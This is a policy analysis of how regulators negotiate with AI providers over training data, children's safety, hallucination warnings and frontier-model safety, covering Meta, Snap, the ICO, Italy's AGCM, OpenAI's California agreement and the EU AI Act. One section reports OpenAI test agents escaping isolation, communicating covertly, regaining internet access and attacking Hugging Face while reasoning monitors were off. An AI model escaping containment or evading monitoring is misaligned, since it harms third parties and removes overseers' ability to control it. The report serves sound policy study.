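| Meta, EU | Planned training on adults' public posts | About 11 months | Notices, objection form, de-identification, filters | Meta reports to the Irish regulator |
| Meta, Britain | The same plan | About three months | Simpler objection form, more time to object | The ICO monitors |
| Meta, Brazil | Training on Brazilian users' data | 59 days for adults; no end date for under-18s | Notices, shorter opt-out, coded identifiers | The ANPD, using evidence from Meta |
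| X, EU | Use of posts from 7 May to 1 August 2024 | Permanently | X must delete those posts | The High Court, if the Irish regulator returns to it |
| LinkedIn, EU | Nothing; the talks came before the start date | Not applicable | Less data, a shorter period, filters, notices | LinkedIn reports to the Irish regulator |

### Models already trained on the data

Meta paused in the EU before the planned training began, so no finished model was in dispute. In the other two suspensions the regulators acted later, and it is unclear what happened to any trained models. X's undertaking to delete the posts, as The Journal reported it, does not appear to mention models already trained on them. If X had finished a training run by August 2024, it could delete every post and keep most of the benefit of training on them. In Brazil, the Future of Privacy Forum could not establish whether Meta had used people's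 data before the order, or what would happen to that data if it had. The ANPD's final decision also gives no details of how Meta would keep children's posts out of the training data.

A company that starts training without asking may lose less than one that asks first. Meta announced its European plan and then waited eleven months to start. X had already been training for almost three months when the Irish regulator went to court, and it gave up only the posts from that period. Ronaldo Lemos, of a Rio de Janeiro think tank, made a related criticism of the Brazilian order in Fortune (2024). He thought punishing Meta, which had been open about its plans, would "very likely" encourage other companies to reveal less. Regulators could weaken the incentive to start without asking by demanding that companies delete models as well as data, but they would first have to prove what data the models were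 trained on.

### Safeguards and the charge of legitimising the practice

The Irish regulator argues for negotiation largely because it is fast and can prevent harm before it happens. Meta's changes were in place 14 months after it first described its plan. Formal cases can take far longer. The regulator's annual report describes a person who asked Meta for their data in 2018. The regulator produced a preliminary draft decision on that request in October 2025, and Meta challenged it in court two months later. If the regulator had relied on an inquiry alone, Meta could have trained several generations of models before the inquiry ended.

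That comparison makes the talks look a little better than they should, because a regulator can suspend training and investigate at the same time, as Brazil's did. The talks also depend heavily on companies' own accounts of what they do. During another Irish inquiry, TikTok maintained that it did not store European users' data on servers in China, but in April 2025 it admitted that it had stored some there. A voluntary report on training filters deserves at least as much suspicion as a company's statements to a formal inquiry.

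Noyb and the consumer groups object to the bargain itself. They argue that companies should ask for consent before training on people's posts, because an opt-out protects only those who see the notice and act on it before training begins. Everyone else is treated as having agreed. They also argue that once a regulator has helped improve the opt-out form, the practice looks lawful even if nobody has decided that it is.

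The Cologne judgment supports this objection, although the judges might have ruled for Meta anyway. The regulator has repeatedly and accurately said that it has approved nothing, but other companies probably care more that Meta and LinkedIn were able to proceed. Still, LinkedIn agreed to train on less data, which protects members who never saw a notice. The critics' case is strongest against measures that leave the default unchanged.

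Negotiation can end in a commitment not to train rather than an opt-out, as it did for private messages in December 2026. The Data Protection Commission says outright in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that training on private messages in this way breaks the GDPR. Its legal argument was stronger than for public posts, since people who write to someone with an AI agent may not know that the agent is reading. The regulator also reached these companies while they were still planning the training. In the case of Grok Bot, by contrast, X had already used the disputed information for training, according to EconoTimes. It is unclear what will happen to any model trained on it.

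## Agreements reached without a ban

OpenAI, Luka and Meta all negotiated while a service or a training plan was on hold. Regulators have also won promises from AI providers without halting a service or plan, by threatening an order, opening a consumer-law case or keeping a company under supervision. These agreements are lower on the enforcement pyramid, and the provider loses nothing while the talks go on.

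### Snap's My AI

In February 2023 Snap added a chatbot called My AI, built on OpenAI's technology, to its messaging app Snapchat. Paying subscribers got it first, and all users in Britain had it by 19 April. Before the general release, 13-to-17-year-olds made up about 35% of its average daily users there.

British law requires a company to assess the risks before using personal data in a way likely to be dangerous for people, and to consult the regulator if a high risk would remain. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes how hard it was to get Snap's assessment. Snap had asked for a meeting in March, but it took place the day after the general release. When the ICO asked informally for the assessment in May, Snap answered that it "was not minded to share it at this stage". After the ICO issued a formal demand, Snap sent the latest version, then redacted copies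 of three earlier ones, and then the full texts on 5 June.

In all four versions of its risk assessment, Snap gave one-word risk ratings without reasons. Each time, it rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it "accepted", yet it had not consulted the ICO. On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice, which sets out the order the regulator intends to make and gives the company a chance to respond. The order would have stopped Snap from processing British users' data for My AI until the ICO confirmed in writing that a new assessment met the law.

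Snap delivered a fifth assessment 47 days later. In it, Snap traced step by step where users' data went, gave reasons for its rating of seven risks, explained why it had rejected other safeguards, and went through all 15 standards in the ICO's code on services for children. In May 2024 the ICO closed the case because it no longer had grounds for the order.

Snap also had to explain the "high" ratings. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that the team had settled on "medium" but recorded it wrongly, then copied the mistake into each new version without noticing. The ICO remarked that Snap had called its process rigorous, but accepted the explanation. Even on that account, the document can't have guided the launch, because nobody read it closely enough to see that its main conclusion about children was wrong.

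Snap should have had a proper assessment before the launch but produced one almost nine months after it. The ICO found that Snap complied "as of 22 November 2023" and imposed no penalty for the earlier period. The ruling is narrow. It did not examine whether Snap had a legal basis for using the data or kept it too long, and it did not endorse Snap's conclusions. Snap had concluded, for example, that people would, if anything, be more guarded with My AI than with older search services, which is an odd assumption because the product was meant to be an "AI best friend".

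### What changed in the product

Snap also made two changes to My AI itself. A notice shown when someone first opened My AI told users not to share sensitive information, and Snap's first three assessments had listed it as a safeguard. Sometime after May 2023, Snap moved that instruction to a support page, although it had evidence that users were sharing such information. The ICO objected in its October notice, and Snap revised the first-use notice in December. In February 2024, Snap told the ICO that parents could now switch My AI off on a teenager's account. Until then, they could only see whether the teenager was using it. The switch helps only families that use Snapchat's parental controls.

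Other safeguards in the fifth assessment predated the enforcement threat. Snap had told the ICO in July 2023 that it signalled to OpenAI's system when a user was aged 13 to 17, and the assessment now listed this among its measures for children. Snap left unchanged some features that the assessment described as relevant to risk. Non-paying users could not remove My AI from the top of their chat list, and Snap kept their conversations until they deleted them or closed their accounts. Snap also added a feature during the dispute, letting users send My AI voice notes between the fourth and fifth assessments.

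Snap changed its documentation a lot but its product only a little. Waldman's criticism of privacy law would lead us to expect this, though the ICO had chosen to enforce a duty to write a document, and that document improved greatly. The missing warning also suggests that such a duty can be useful. Snap restored the warning because an official compared what the company had written with what users saw on their screens.

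The ICO called the case a "warning shot for industry" in *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) and promised to keep monitoring My AI. But other companies could conclude that a provider can launch first and do the assessment properly once a regulator threatens to act. The ICO could fairly reply that Snap fixed the assessment in under seven weeks, and that shutting down a popular service over it would have been excessive. A modest fine for the late assessment would have discouraged this approach without being excessive.

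### Ten promises to the British regulator

The ICO next tried to deal with the largest developers together. After a consultation that drew more than 200 responses, *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (Almond, 2024) reported "a serious lack of transparency", especially about training data. Stephen Almond was the ICO director who had signed the Snap decision.

In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products run on. Stan reports that it chose eleven companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data. On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of them had made or committed to changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. It had paused its work with the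 eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

The phrase "made, or committed to make" covers two very different things. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives an example of each:

- Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for people who do not use its products. The policy now explains the separate purposes for which the company uses personal data at each stage of developing a model.
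- Apple has said that it will update its privacy documents and its written assessment of whether it has a legitimate interest in using the data. The new versions are to cover the purposes of using training data, Apple's safety measures and the filters that exclude some data.

The article reports that the other eight made changes but does not describe them. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) summarises the changes overall as clearer information, better ways for people to use their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards. Most of these are among the more limited promises a provider can make. Anthropic's change is complete and anyone can read it, but it describes the company's practice without altering it. Describing Apple's filters does not improve them either, though the filters could matter more, depending on what they remove.

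*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) lists the ICO's four demands of developers. They must identify a lawful basis for training on personal data, explain what they do, let people use their rights, and show that their safeguards "materially reduce risk". The last demand is the most likely to affect how models behave, because a privacy policy cannot stop outsiders from extracting training data. The ICO pointed to growing evidence that they can do this, and that the extracted data can include passwords and the keys that give programs access to other systems.

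### How the ICO will check, and what it cannot yet solve

The ICO says that it is monitoring the developers' progress, but Poireault's account mentions no timetable or method. The ICO has promised to keep working with developers that "engage constructively", and to step in where companies expose people to avoidable harm or proceed without adequate safeguards. This is close to the textbook version of responsive regulation. The ICO's investigation of xAI concerns sexualised images and the use of personal data by Grok. Nothing suggests that xAI had broken a promise made in the programme, so the investigation does not show that the threat of enforcement works.

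The regulator's own measure of success is also weak, because it counts people who might benefit. The ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (January 2026) credited the regulator's work with changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and predicted benefits for the estimated 18 million people in Britain who use AI. A better test would be to repeat the 2024 transparency review and compare the same companies on the same points.

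Companies may be unable to promise a solution to some of the problems. The ICO acknowledges that the way developers currently train foundation models makes it technically hard to comply with British data protection law. It has raised this with the government and says that regulators, ministers and industry will have to work on it together.

Sensitive data is the clearest example. The law allows companies to use information about matters such as health, religion and sexuality only under listed conditions. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, a lawyer's comparison of British and EU guidance, calls this "a known problem without a solution", because none of the conditions fits the training of models neatly. A developer that collects text from much of the web will pick up some sensitive data whether it wants to or not. In draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board suggests that such accidental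 collection may escape the strict ban, case by case, if four conditions hold:

1. The processing resembles what a search engine does.
2. The developer did not mean to collect the sensitive data.
3. It was genuinely difficult to know beforehand whether the collection would capture such data.
4. The developer takes steps to prevent the data from spreading.

Regulators are thus bargaining over both what the law should require and how companies comply with it. A generous reading is that the ICO is being honest, since threats achieve little when nobody knows how to comply without giving up the product. Edelman's work suggests a less generous reading, in which an industry adopts a practice so widely that the law eventually changes to accommodate it.

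The ICO also works under political pressure. In January 2026 the Technology Secretary and the Business Secretary asked it for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation", building on its earlier commitments to support economic growth (ICO, 2026). The request gives the ICO a reason to put more weight on companies' interests, though it is not evidence that companies have captured the regulator. In the capture model described earlier, even a fairly small weight on those interests was enough to stop a regulator from punishing evasion.

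There is still a good case for the programme. Negotiating with ten companies at once reduces the worry that a cautious developer will fall behind a careless one. The programme also brought in DeepSeek, which had rebuffed Italy's data protection authority but tended to cooperate when regulators' requests were easy to meet.

### Italy's warnings about false answers

The AGCM, Italy's consumer authority, reached narrower, more detailed settlements over hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The settlement with DeepSeek was announced in January 2026, and those with Mistral and Nova AI were announced in April.

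Before the case, DeepSeek's only notice to users, which was not in Italian, said that its answers were "for reference only". According to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, DeepSeek must now show a permanent banner in Italian under the text box, reading "Content generated by AI" and "Always verify the accuracy of the responses, which may contain inaccuracies". The banner links to the terms and conditions, which DeepSeek also agreed to translate. A second banner appears in the conversation when a user asks about law, medicine or money.

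The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* describes the other two companies' commitments. Mistral agreed to show a warning in chats with its chatbot, Le Chat, that reads roughly "Le Chat may make mistakes. Please check responses". It also agreed to translate its website and help centre into Italian and to make its terms easier to find, from the app store page to the chat itself. Nova AI gives users one interface to several other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but some users may have thought they were talking to a single chatbot of its own. It now has to explain that it provides access to other companies' models and add the warning about mistakes.

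| Company | Warning in the chat | Other commitments |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Permanent Italian banner, plus another on sensitive topics | Italian terms, staff training, work to reduce false answers |
| Mistral | Permanent Italian disclaimer | Italian website and help centre, terms that are easier to find |
| Nova AI | Permanent Italian disclaimer | A clear statement that it only passes on other companies' models |

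If a company fails to comply within 120 days, the AGCM can reopen its case and impose a fine of up to about $11.6 million. The AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) reports that the companies had added the disclaimers by 30 April. These were the most visible of the promised changes and the quickest to arrive, as might be expected, since a line of text is easy to add.

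The settlement left DeepSeek exposed to possible action by a second Italian regulator. The AGCM had asked AGCom, the communications regulator, for its opinion on the case. AGCom declined and reserved the right to act on its own, because it thought DeepSeek might fall under the EU's Digital Services Act, which AGCom enforces. The AGCM disagreed, partly because users can turn off DeepSeek's web search. Disputes like this can make settling less attractive, because a provider gains less from its concessions if a second regulator can still open a case on the same product.

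### A duty to warn and a duty to reduce errors

Under its agreement, DeepSeek must warn users in a banner that answers may be wrong and invest in better technology, which is supposed to reduce the number of wrong answers.

The best argument for the duty to warn is that providers can comply with it. Nobody knows how to eliminate hallucinations, so a strict duty to be accurate would amount to a ban on chatbots. But any provider can add a warning within weeks, even a company like Nova AI that cannot retrain models belonging to others, and anyone can check the warning by opening the site. The duty also suits consumer law, which aims to give people the information they need to decide for themselves.

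A permanent banner looks the same under a correct answer and a false one, so users have to check everything, and people often ask a chatbot because they cannot easily check. Many will stop noticing the banner after a few days. DeepSeek's extra banner on legal, medical and financial questions is a better design because it appears where a mistake is likely to do the most harm, but users still have to do the checking. A warning also does not satisfy the duty to keep personal data accurate, as the European taskforce on ChatGPT pointed out.

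A duty to reduce errors helps people who never read the warning. It may also help users outside Italy, because a provider that improves its model has little reason to limit the better version to one country. According to GALA, the AGCM welcomed that DeepSeek's promise addressed the problem "at its very root". DeepSeek said it would first filter its training data carefully, then train the model further on specialised questions and answers, and finally let the model consult outside sources in real time, with priority for reputable ones.

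As described, however, the commitment sets no numerical target, so DeepSeek could carry out all three stages and still have a model that makes as many mistakes as before. DeepSeek had also told the AGCM during the case that it was already improving its training data and letting its models look things up. The commitment may therefore include a good deal of work the company was doing anyway, and competition with other chatbots gives it a reason to continue.

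Setting a target error rate would also be difficult, because the rate depends heavily on the questions. A developer can lower it by training the model to decline more questions, which would make the model less useful. If the AGCM had set a target on a known test, DeepSeek could have trained its model for that test. A more modest duty would be to test each new model on a varied set of Italian questions and publish the results, including how often the model refused to answer.

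DeepSeek's error rate is unusually easy to check because anyone can download its models. Researchers could test versions from before and after the settlement on the same questions without the company's help. They would learn whether errors had fallen, but not whether the AGCM's action was the cause. The downloaded models would also lack any web search that DeepSeek adds on its own site.

### What outsiders can read

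The three sets of agreements differ as much in what the public can see of them as in what they require.

| Agreement | What the regulator published | What an outsider can test | What is hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snap's My AI | A redacted decision, with the old and new notices | The notice and the parental switch | How Snap and its partners handle conversations |
| The ICO programme | The ten names, the kinds of change and its expectations of developers | Public privacy policies and request forms | Training filters and internal assessments |
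| The AGCM's commitments | The decision and the commitments for each company | Warnings, translations and DeepSeek's downloadable models | How DeepSeek filters its training data |

The Italian model is the most useful to outsiders. The AGCM published the text of each company's commitments alongside its announcement, so a consumer group can compare the commitments with the company's website and complain if they differ. Under the ICO programme, anyone can read Anthropic's new policy, but a change described publicly only as a "tougher assessment" is much harder to judge.

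The Snap decision falls in between. It is about 60 pages long and quotes the fifth assessment at length, so a reader can follow the ICO's reasoning closely. But the redactions remove some details of how Snap screens images and answers. They also remove the number of teenagers who used My AI, leaving only percentages, so a researcher could not use the decision to work out how many children the product had reached before Snap assessed the risks properly.

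Companies have good reasons to want confidentiality. Snap at first withheld links to internal documents, saying that material it had given another regulator had recently put its security at risk. Developers may also tell a regulator more if they know that competitors will not read it. These reasons apply to technical details and security measures, but not to what each company promised, when it is due and whether the regulator has confirmed that it was done. A regulator could publish that information for all ten developers without revealing how their models work.

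## Safety agreements with developers of the most capable models

Most negotiated agreements with AI providers concern personal data, warnings or children's access. The most capable models also raise more severe risks, such as AI agents that attack other companies' computers after their developer loses control of them. The fullest attempt to negotiate over such risks came in October 2025, when OpenAI made written safety promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which provides some early evidence of how well the promises work.

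### What OpenAI promised in order to restructure

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a commercial subsidiary under its control. In December 2024 it proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have lost control of the business and run charitable projects in fields such as health and education.

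State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring, which put it on the path to selling shares to the public. The two attorneys general could obstruct that plan, though they were not threatening to shut down ChatGPT. California's Rob Bonta described a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Delaware's Kathy Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and made OpenAI's promises a condition for not objecting, according to the Delaware Attorney General's Office (2025).

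The main safety terms appear in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Directors' duties | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests |
| Safety and Security Committee | This committee of the nonprofit can require safety measures and stop a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it |
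| Independence | The committee's chair stays off the company's board, and within a year one more director must serve only the nonprofit |
| Access | The chair can attend the company's board meetings, and the company must give the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs |
| Reporting | Senior executives are available to meet the state every quarter, and the company publishes a progress report every year |
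| Notice | The nonprofit gives 21 days' warning before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a cut in its power to appoint directors |

These terms apply to every model OpenAI develops, whereas DeepSeek and Snap made promises about particular products. The terms mostly settle who makes safety decisions and leave the content of those decisions open. No term requires a particular test or sets a standard for keeping experimental agents off the internet. On teenagers, OpenAI promises only to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to them. A reasonable defence of this approach is that a technical rule written in 2025 could soon be out of date, while a committee can respond to new models.

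The committee has also had its powers since September 2024, and the agreement preserves them in line with OpenAI's existing practice. The attorneys general did stop OpenAI from abandoning nonprofit control. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit, judges the result much better than the company's original proposal but a significant step down from the old structure.

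### Who can enforce the terms

Either side can take a dispute over the California agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. These terms make it much stronger than an informal commitment. But the agreement sets no fine for a breach, and the state gave up its main leverage when it let the restructuring go ahead.

Delaware's attorney general can also sue, but members of the public cannot, although OpenAI's mission is supposed to benefit everyone. Campaign groups can only press the attorneys general to act. One coalition has asked Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI's planned share sale, according to the Economic Security Project. The sale might give him new leverage, but the agreement does not specifically list a share sale among the events that require 21 days' notice.

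The duty to consider only the mission is hard to enforce because it governs directors' reasons. If the board approves a risky model, an outsider can see the approval but not whether the directors were thinking about humanity or the share price. Most directors sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the business, and owe duties to both. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

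The nonprofit also has a financial interest in the company's growth. It received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion at the time (KPBS, 2025), and will receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that the prospect of more shares could bias the safety committee towards releasing models quickly. The coalition also points out that other shareholders can, with a two-thirds majority, remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months.

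### The first year under the agreement

OpenAI has met the term that outsiders can check most easily. On 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, as the second director to serve only the nonprofit. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the company, calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. The appointment came about six weeks before the deadline, during the uproar over Hugging Face. Still, the term did not require a director with a background in safety.

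The safety committee also appears to use its powers. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for models to be delayed twice and met no resistance. Its requests for more information had delayed other models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). These delays are better evidence of a working safety process than any policy document. It is unclear whether the agreement caused them, however, because the committee already had its powers and OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee used them.

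The Hugging Face attack shows the limits of those powers. The coalition's chronology begins on 12 May 2026, when OpenAI's agents started communicating on an improvised message board, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

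The agents then regained access to the internet, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct were not running on these evaluations.

The committee's clearest power, stopping a release, was of little use because the models did the damage during testing. Its authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded better isolation or monitoring. But its members are part-time directors who depend on staff to report problems, and it is not publicly known whether they heard about the earlier escapes. The chair's right to see information shared with the company's board does not help if engineers resume a test without telling the board.

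The company must give the nonprofit the resources it reasonably needs, but the coalition found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the business. The *Report Card* also criticises OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams over about two years. OpenAI dissolved some of them before the agreement, which does not require it to keep any particular team. The state had negotiated a right for directors to intervene, but OpenAI's engineers did not keep the agents contained long enough for intervention to make a difference.

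### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta's office opened an investigation and then, on 30 September 2026, served OpenAI with a subpoena for information. The office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. On 16 November, the state sued both the company and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

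The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment that those models could exploit. The state also alleges that the company misled customers and the public by assuring them that it ran such tests under strict control.

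California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. The company told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

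This dispute seems to overlap with the 2025 agreement, in which OpenAI promised the state "timely information about its operations" before regular meetings. But the complaint is based on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and its opening allegations do not mention the agreement. It is unclear whether the state relies on the agreement's safety terms elsewhere in the case.

The state had good reasons to start with those laws. They let it seek penalties and profits, which the agreement does not provide for, and do not require it to prove what the directors were thinking. The agreement leaves both sides free to pursue other litigation, so OpenAI's promises could not have given it immunity.

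California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged violations and return any money it obtained improperly. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted only the 80 or so testing incidents, the penalties would total about $400,000 for the two defendants together, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer who received a false assurance. The order to change practices probably matters more, because it could set the technical standards missing from the 2025 agreement.

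OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general. The point about other labs is fair, since models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems, but it does not address the allegations that OpenAI ignored warning signs and withheld information from the state.

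A gap in California's law on the most capable models made voluntary disclosure more important. According to KQED, developers must report critical safety incidents only if they kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The regular meetings promised in 2025 could have partly filled this gap, but only if OpenAI chose to raise the earlier escapes or the state knew enough to ask about them.

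### How a commitment becomes binding under the EU AI Act

The EU has written this kind of bargaining into the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Its AI Office supervises their providers. A case can develop in these steps:

1. **Information request, Article 91.** The Commission demands documents or other information it needs to check whether the provider complies. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue", or organised talks, with the provider first.
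2. **Evaluation, Article 92.** If the information is not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers from the most capable models.
3. **Structured dialogue, Article 93.** The Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict or withdraw the model. Before it does so, the AI Office may open another round of talks.
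4. **Binding commitments, Article 93(3).** If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk during the talks, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.
5. **Fines, Article 101.** The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do this for breaking the Act's rules, withholding information or access, giving misleading answers, or ignoring a measure the Commission has requested.

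The Act does not expressly require the Commission to test a model before accepting commitments, so if a provider offers them early, the Commission might close the case before anyone outside the company has examined the model. A careful Commission would use its testing powers first, because it needs to know how large the risk is to judge whether the commitments would reduce it.

Article 101 of the AI Act does not specifically list breaking a binding commitment as an offence, although EU competition law provides for fines in that situation. The Commission would probably argue that the provider had failed to carry out a requested measure or had broken the underlying rule. Under the Act, the Commission must take commitments into account when it sets a fine, which gives providers a reason to make them even if the case does not close.

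OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first to test this procedure. By early December 2026, the Commission's questions about their escaped agents had not led to a formal investigation, and neither company had publicly offered commitments under Article 93.

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue the Act does not cover these tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market. If that exemption covers the attacks, the Commission could have wide powers over a finished model but few over the experiments that make it dangerous.

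There are two replies based on the Act's text. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from "the development" of a model, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real companies. The second reply is weaker, because the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside one. Until a court decides, a provider can use the uncertainty to negotiate easier terms.

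### Voluntary pledges without a legal threat

In September 2026 the White House presented the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which companies were starting to adopt by early October. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes it as a self-regulatory safety framework. It has little legal threat behind it, unlike the agreements that attorneys general and the Commission can enforce.

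The framework is too new to have much of a record, but researchers have studied earlier pledges of the same kind. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) assessed 16 companies that had signed up to eight commitments from 2023 onwards. It scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half.

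The companies did worst on their commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A thief who copies these files can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so this commitment was among the most important for preventing serious misuse. The study measured whether outsiders could see that companies had kept their word, and companies have reason to keep security details secret, so a zero does not prove that a company had poor security.

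At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies also promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. All 12 companies had published a framework as promised, but the frameworks fell far short of the standards of those industries.

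Neither study compares similar companies with and without a legal threat, so the studies cannot show how much difference enforcement would have made. They suggest that public pressure is better at getting companies to publish documents than at getting them to prove what they do internally.

### Specificity, verification and sanctions

| Agreement | How specific it is | Who verifies it | What a breach can cost |
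|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreement with California | Precise about committees, directors and notice, vague about technical safety | The attorney general, through meetings and notices, relying largely on OpenAI's information | A court case, but no fixed penalty |
| Binding commitments under the AI Act | Depends on what the provider offers and the Commission accepts | The Commission, which can demand information and test the model | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, with some doubt about how they apply to a broken commitment |
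| Voluntary White House pledges | Broad aims in the 2023 version, such as testing models before release | Mainly outsiders reading what companies publish | No penalty in the pledges themselves, though false public claims can lead to a lawsuit |

The EU has the best verification tools because it can examine a model without relying on the provider's description. California has the most detailed agreement already in force, but many of its details concern corporate structure. It is easy to verify that a company has appointed a new director, but verifying that a testing environment is secure requires technical access and people who know what to look for.

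The distinction between voluntary and enforceable promises is less clear than the table suggests. California's lawsuit treats OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure testing as potentially deceptive. A company that publicly signs the White House commitment and then ignores it could face a similar claim. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the FTC also served OpenAI and Anthropic with demands for safety information on 14 October 2026. The risk of legal action gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer.

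OpenAI's own safety policies provide some evidence of that second effect. In its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy, the company promises to stop developing a model further if it reaches a critical level of dangerous capability. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It can face penalties in California if it breaks the Frontier Governance Framework.

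Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI's newer, legally enforceable policy is narrower than its Preparedness Framework. The newer policy leaves out the promise to stop development and makes outside input on testing optional (OpenAI "may" seek it). It applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, while the Preparedness Framework covers models the company uses internally.

The older policy was not always reliable either. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year but had not updated it for more than 16 months when it announced a revision in August 2026. OpenAI did, however, pause some training and testing when its Astra model, then unreleased, approached the critical level for cyberattacks. A narrow promise that a state can enforce may protect the public better than a broad one that the company can rewrite at will, but the narrow promise here largely leaves out unreleased models,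 which were the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

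## Tests after a promised fix: Grok's image tools

For most of the promises described so far, the evidence that a provider kept them comes from the provider itself, but reporters and researchers tested the promised fix to Grok's image tools. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X got Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI, to produce millions of sexualised pictures, many of them altered photos of real people. X announced restrictions within about three weeks, under pressure from authorities in Europe, Asia and the United States, and the testing began almost at once.

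### How many images

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 20,000 images that the Grok account posted on X between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting them by content. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* reports that 53% showed people in minimal attire, mostly women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The 2% figure is rough because Google's Gemini model judged the ages. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) adds that these young people were not necessarily in minimal attire. It also reports that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to someone else's post, which suggests that users were mostly asking Grok to change other people's photos.

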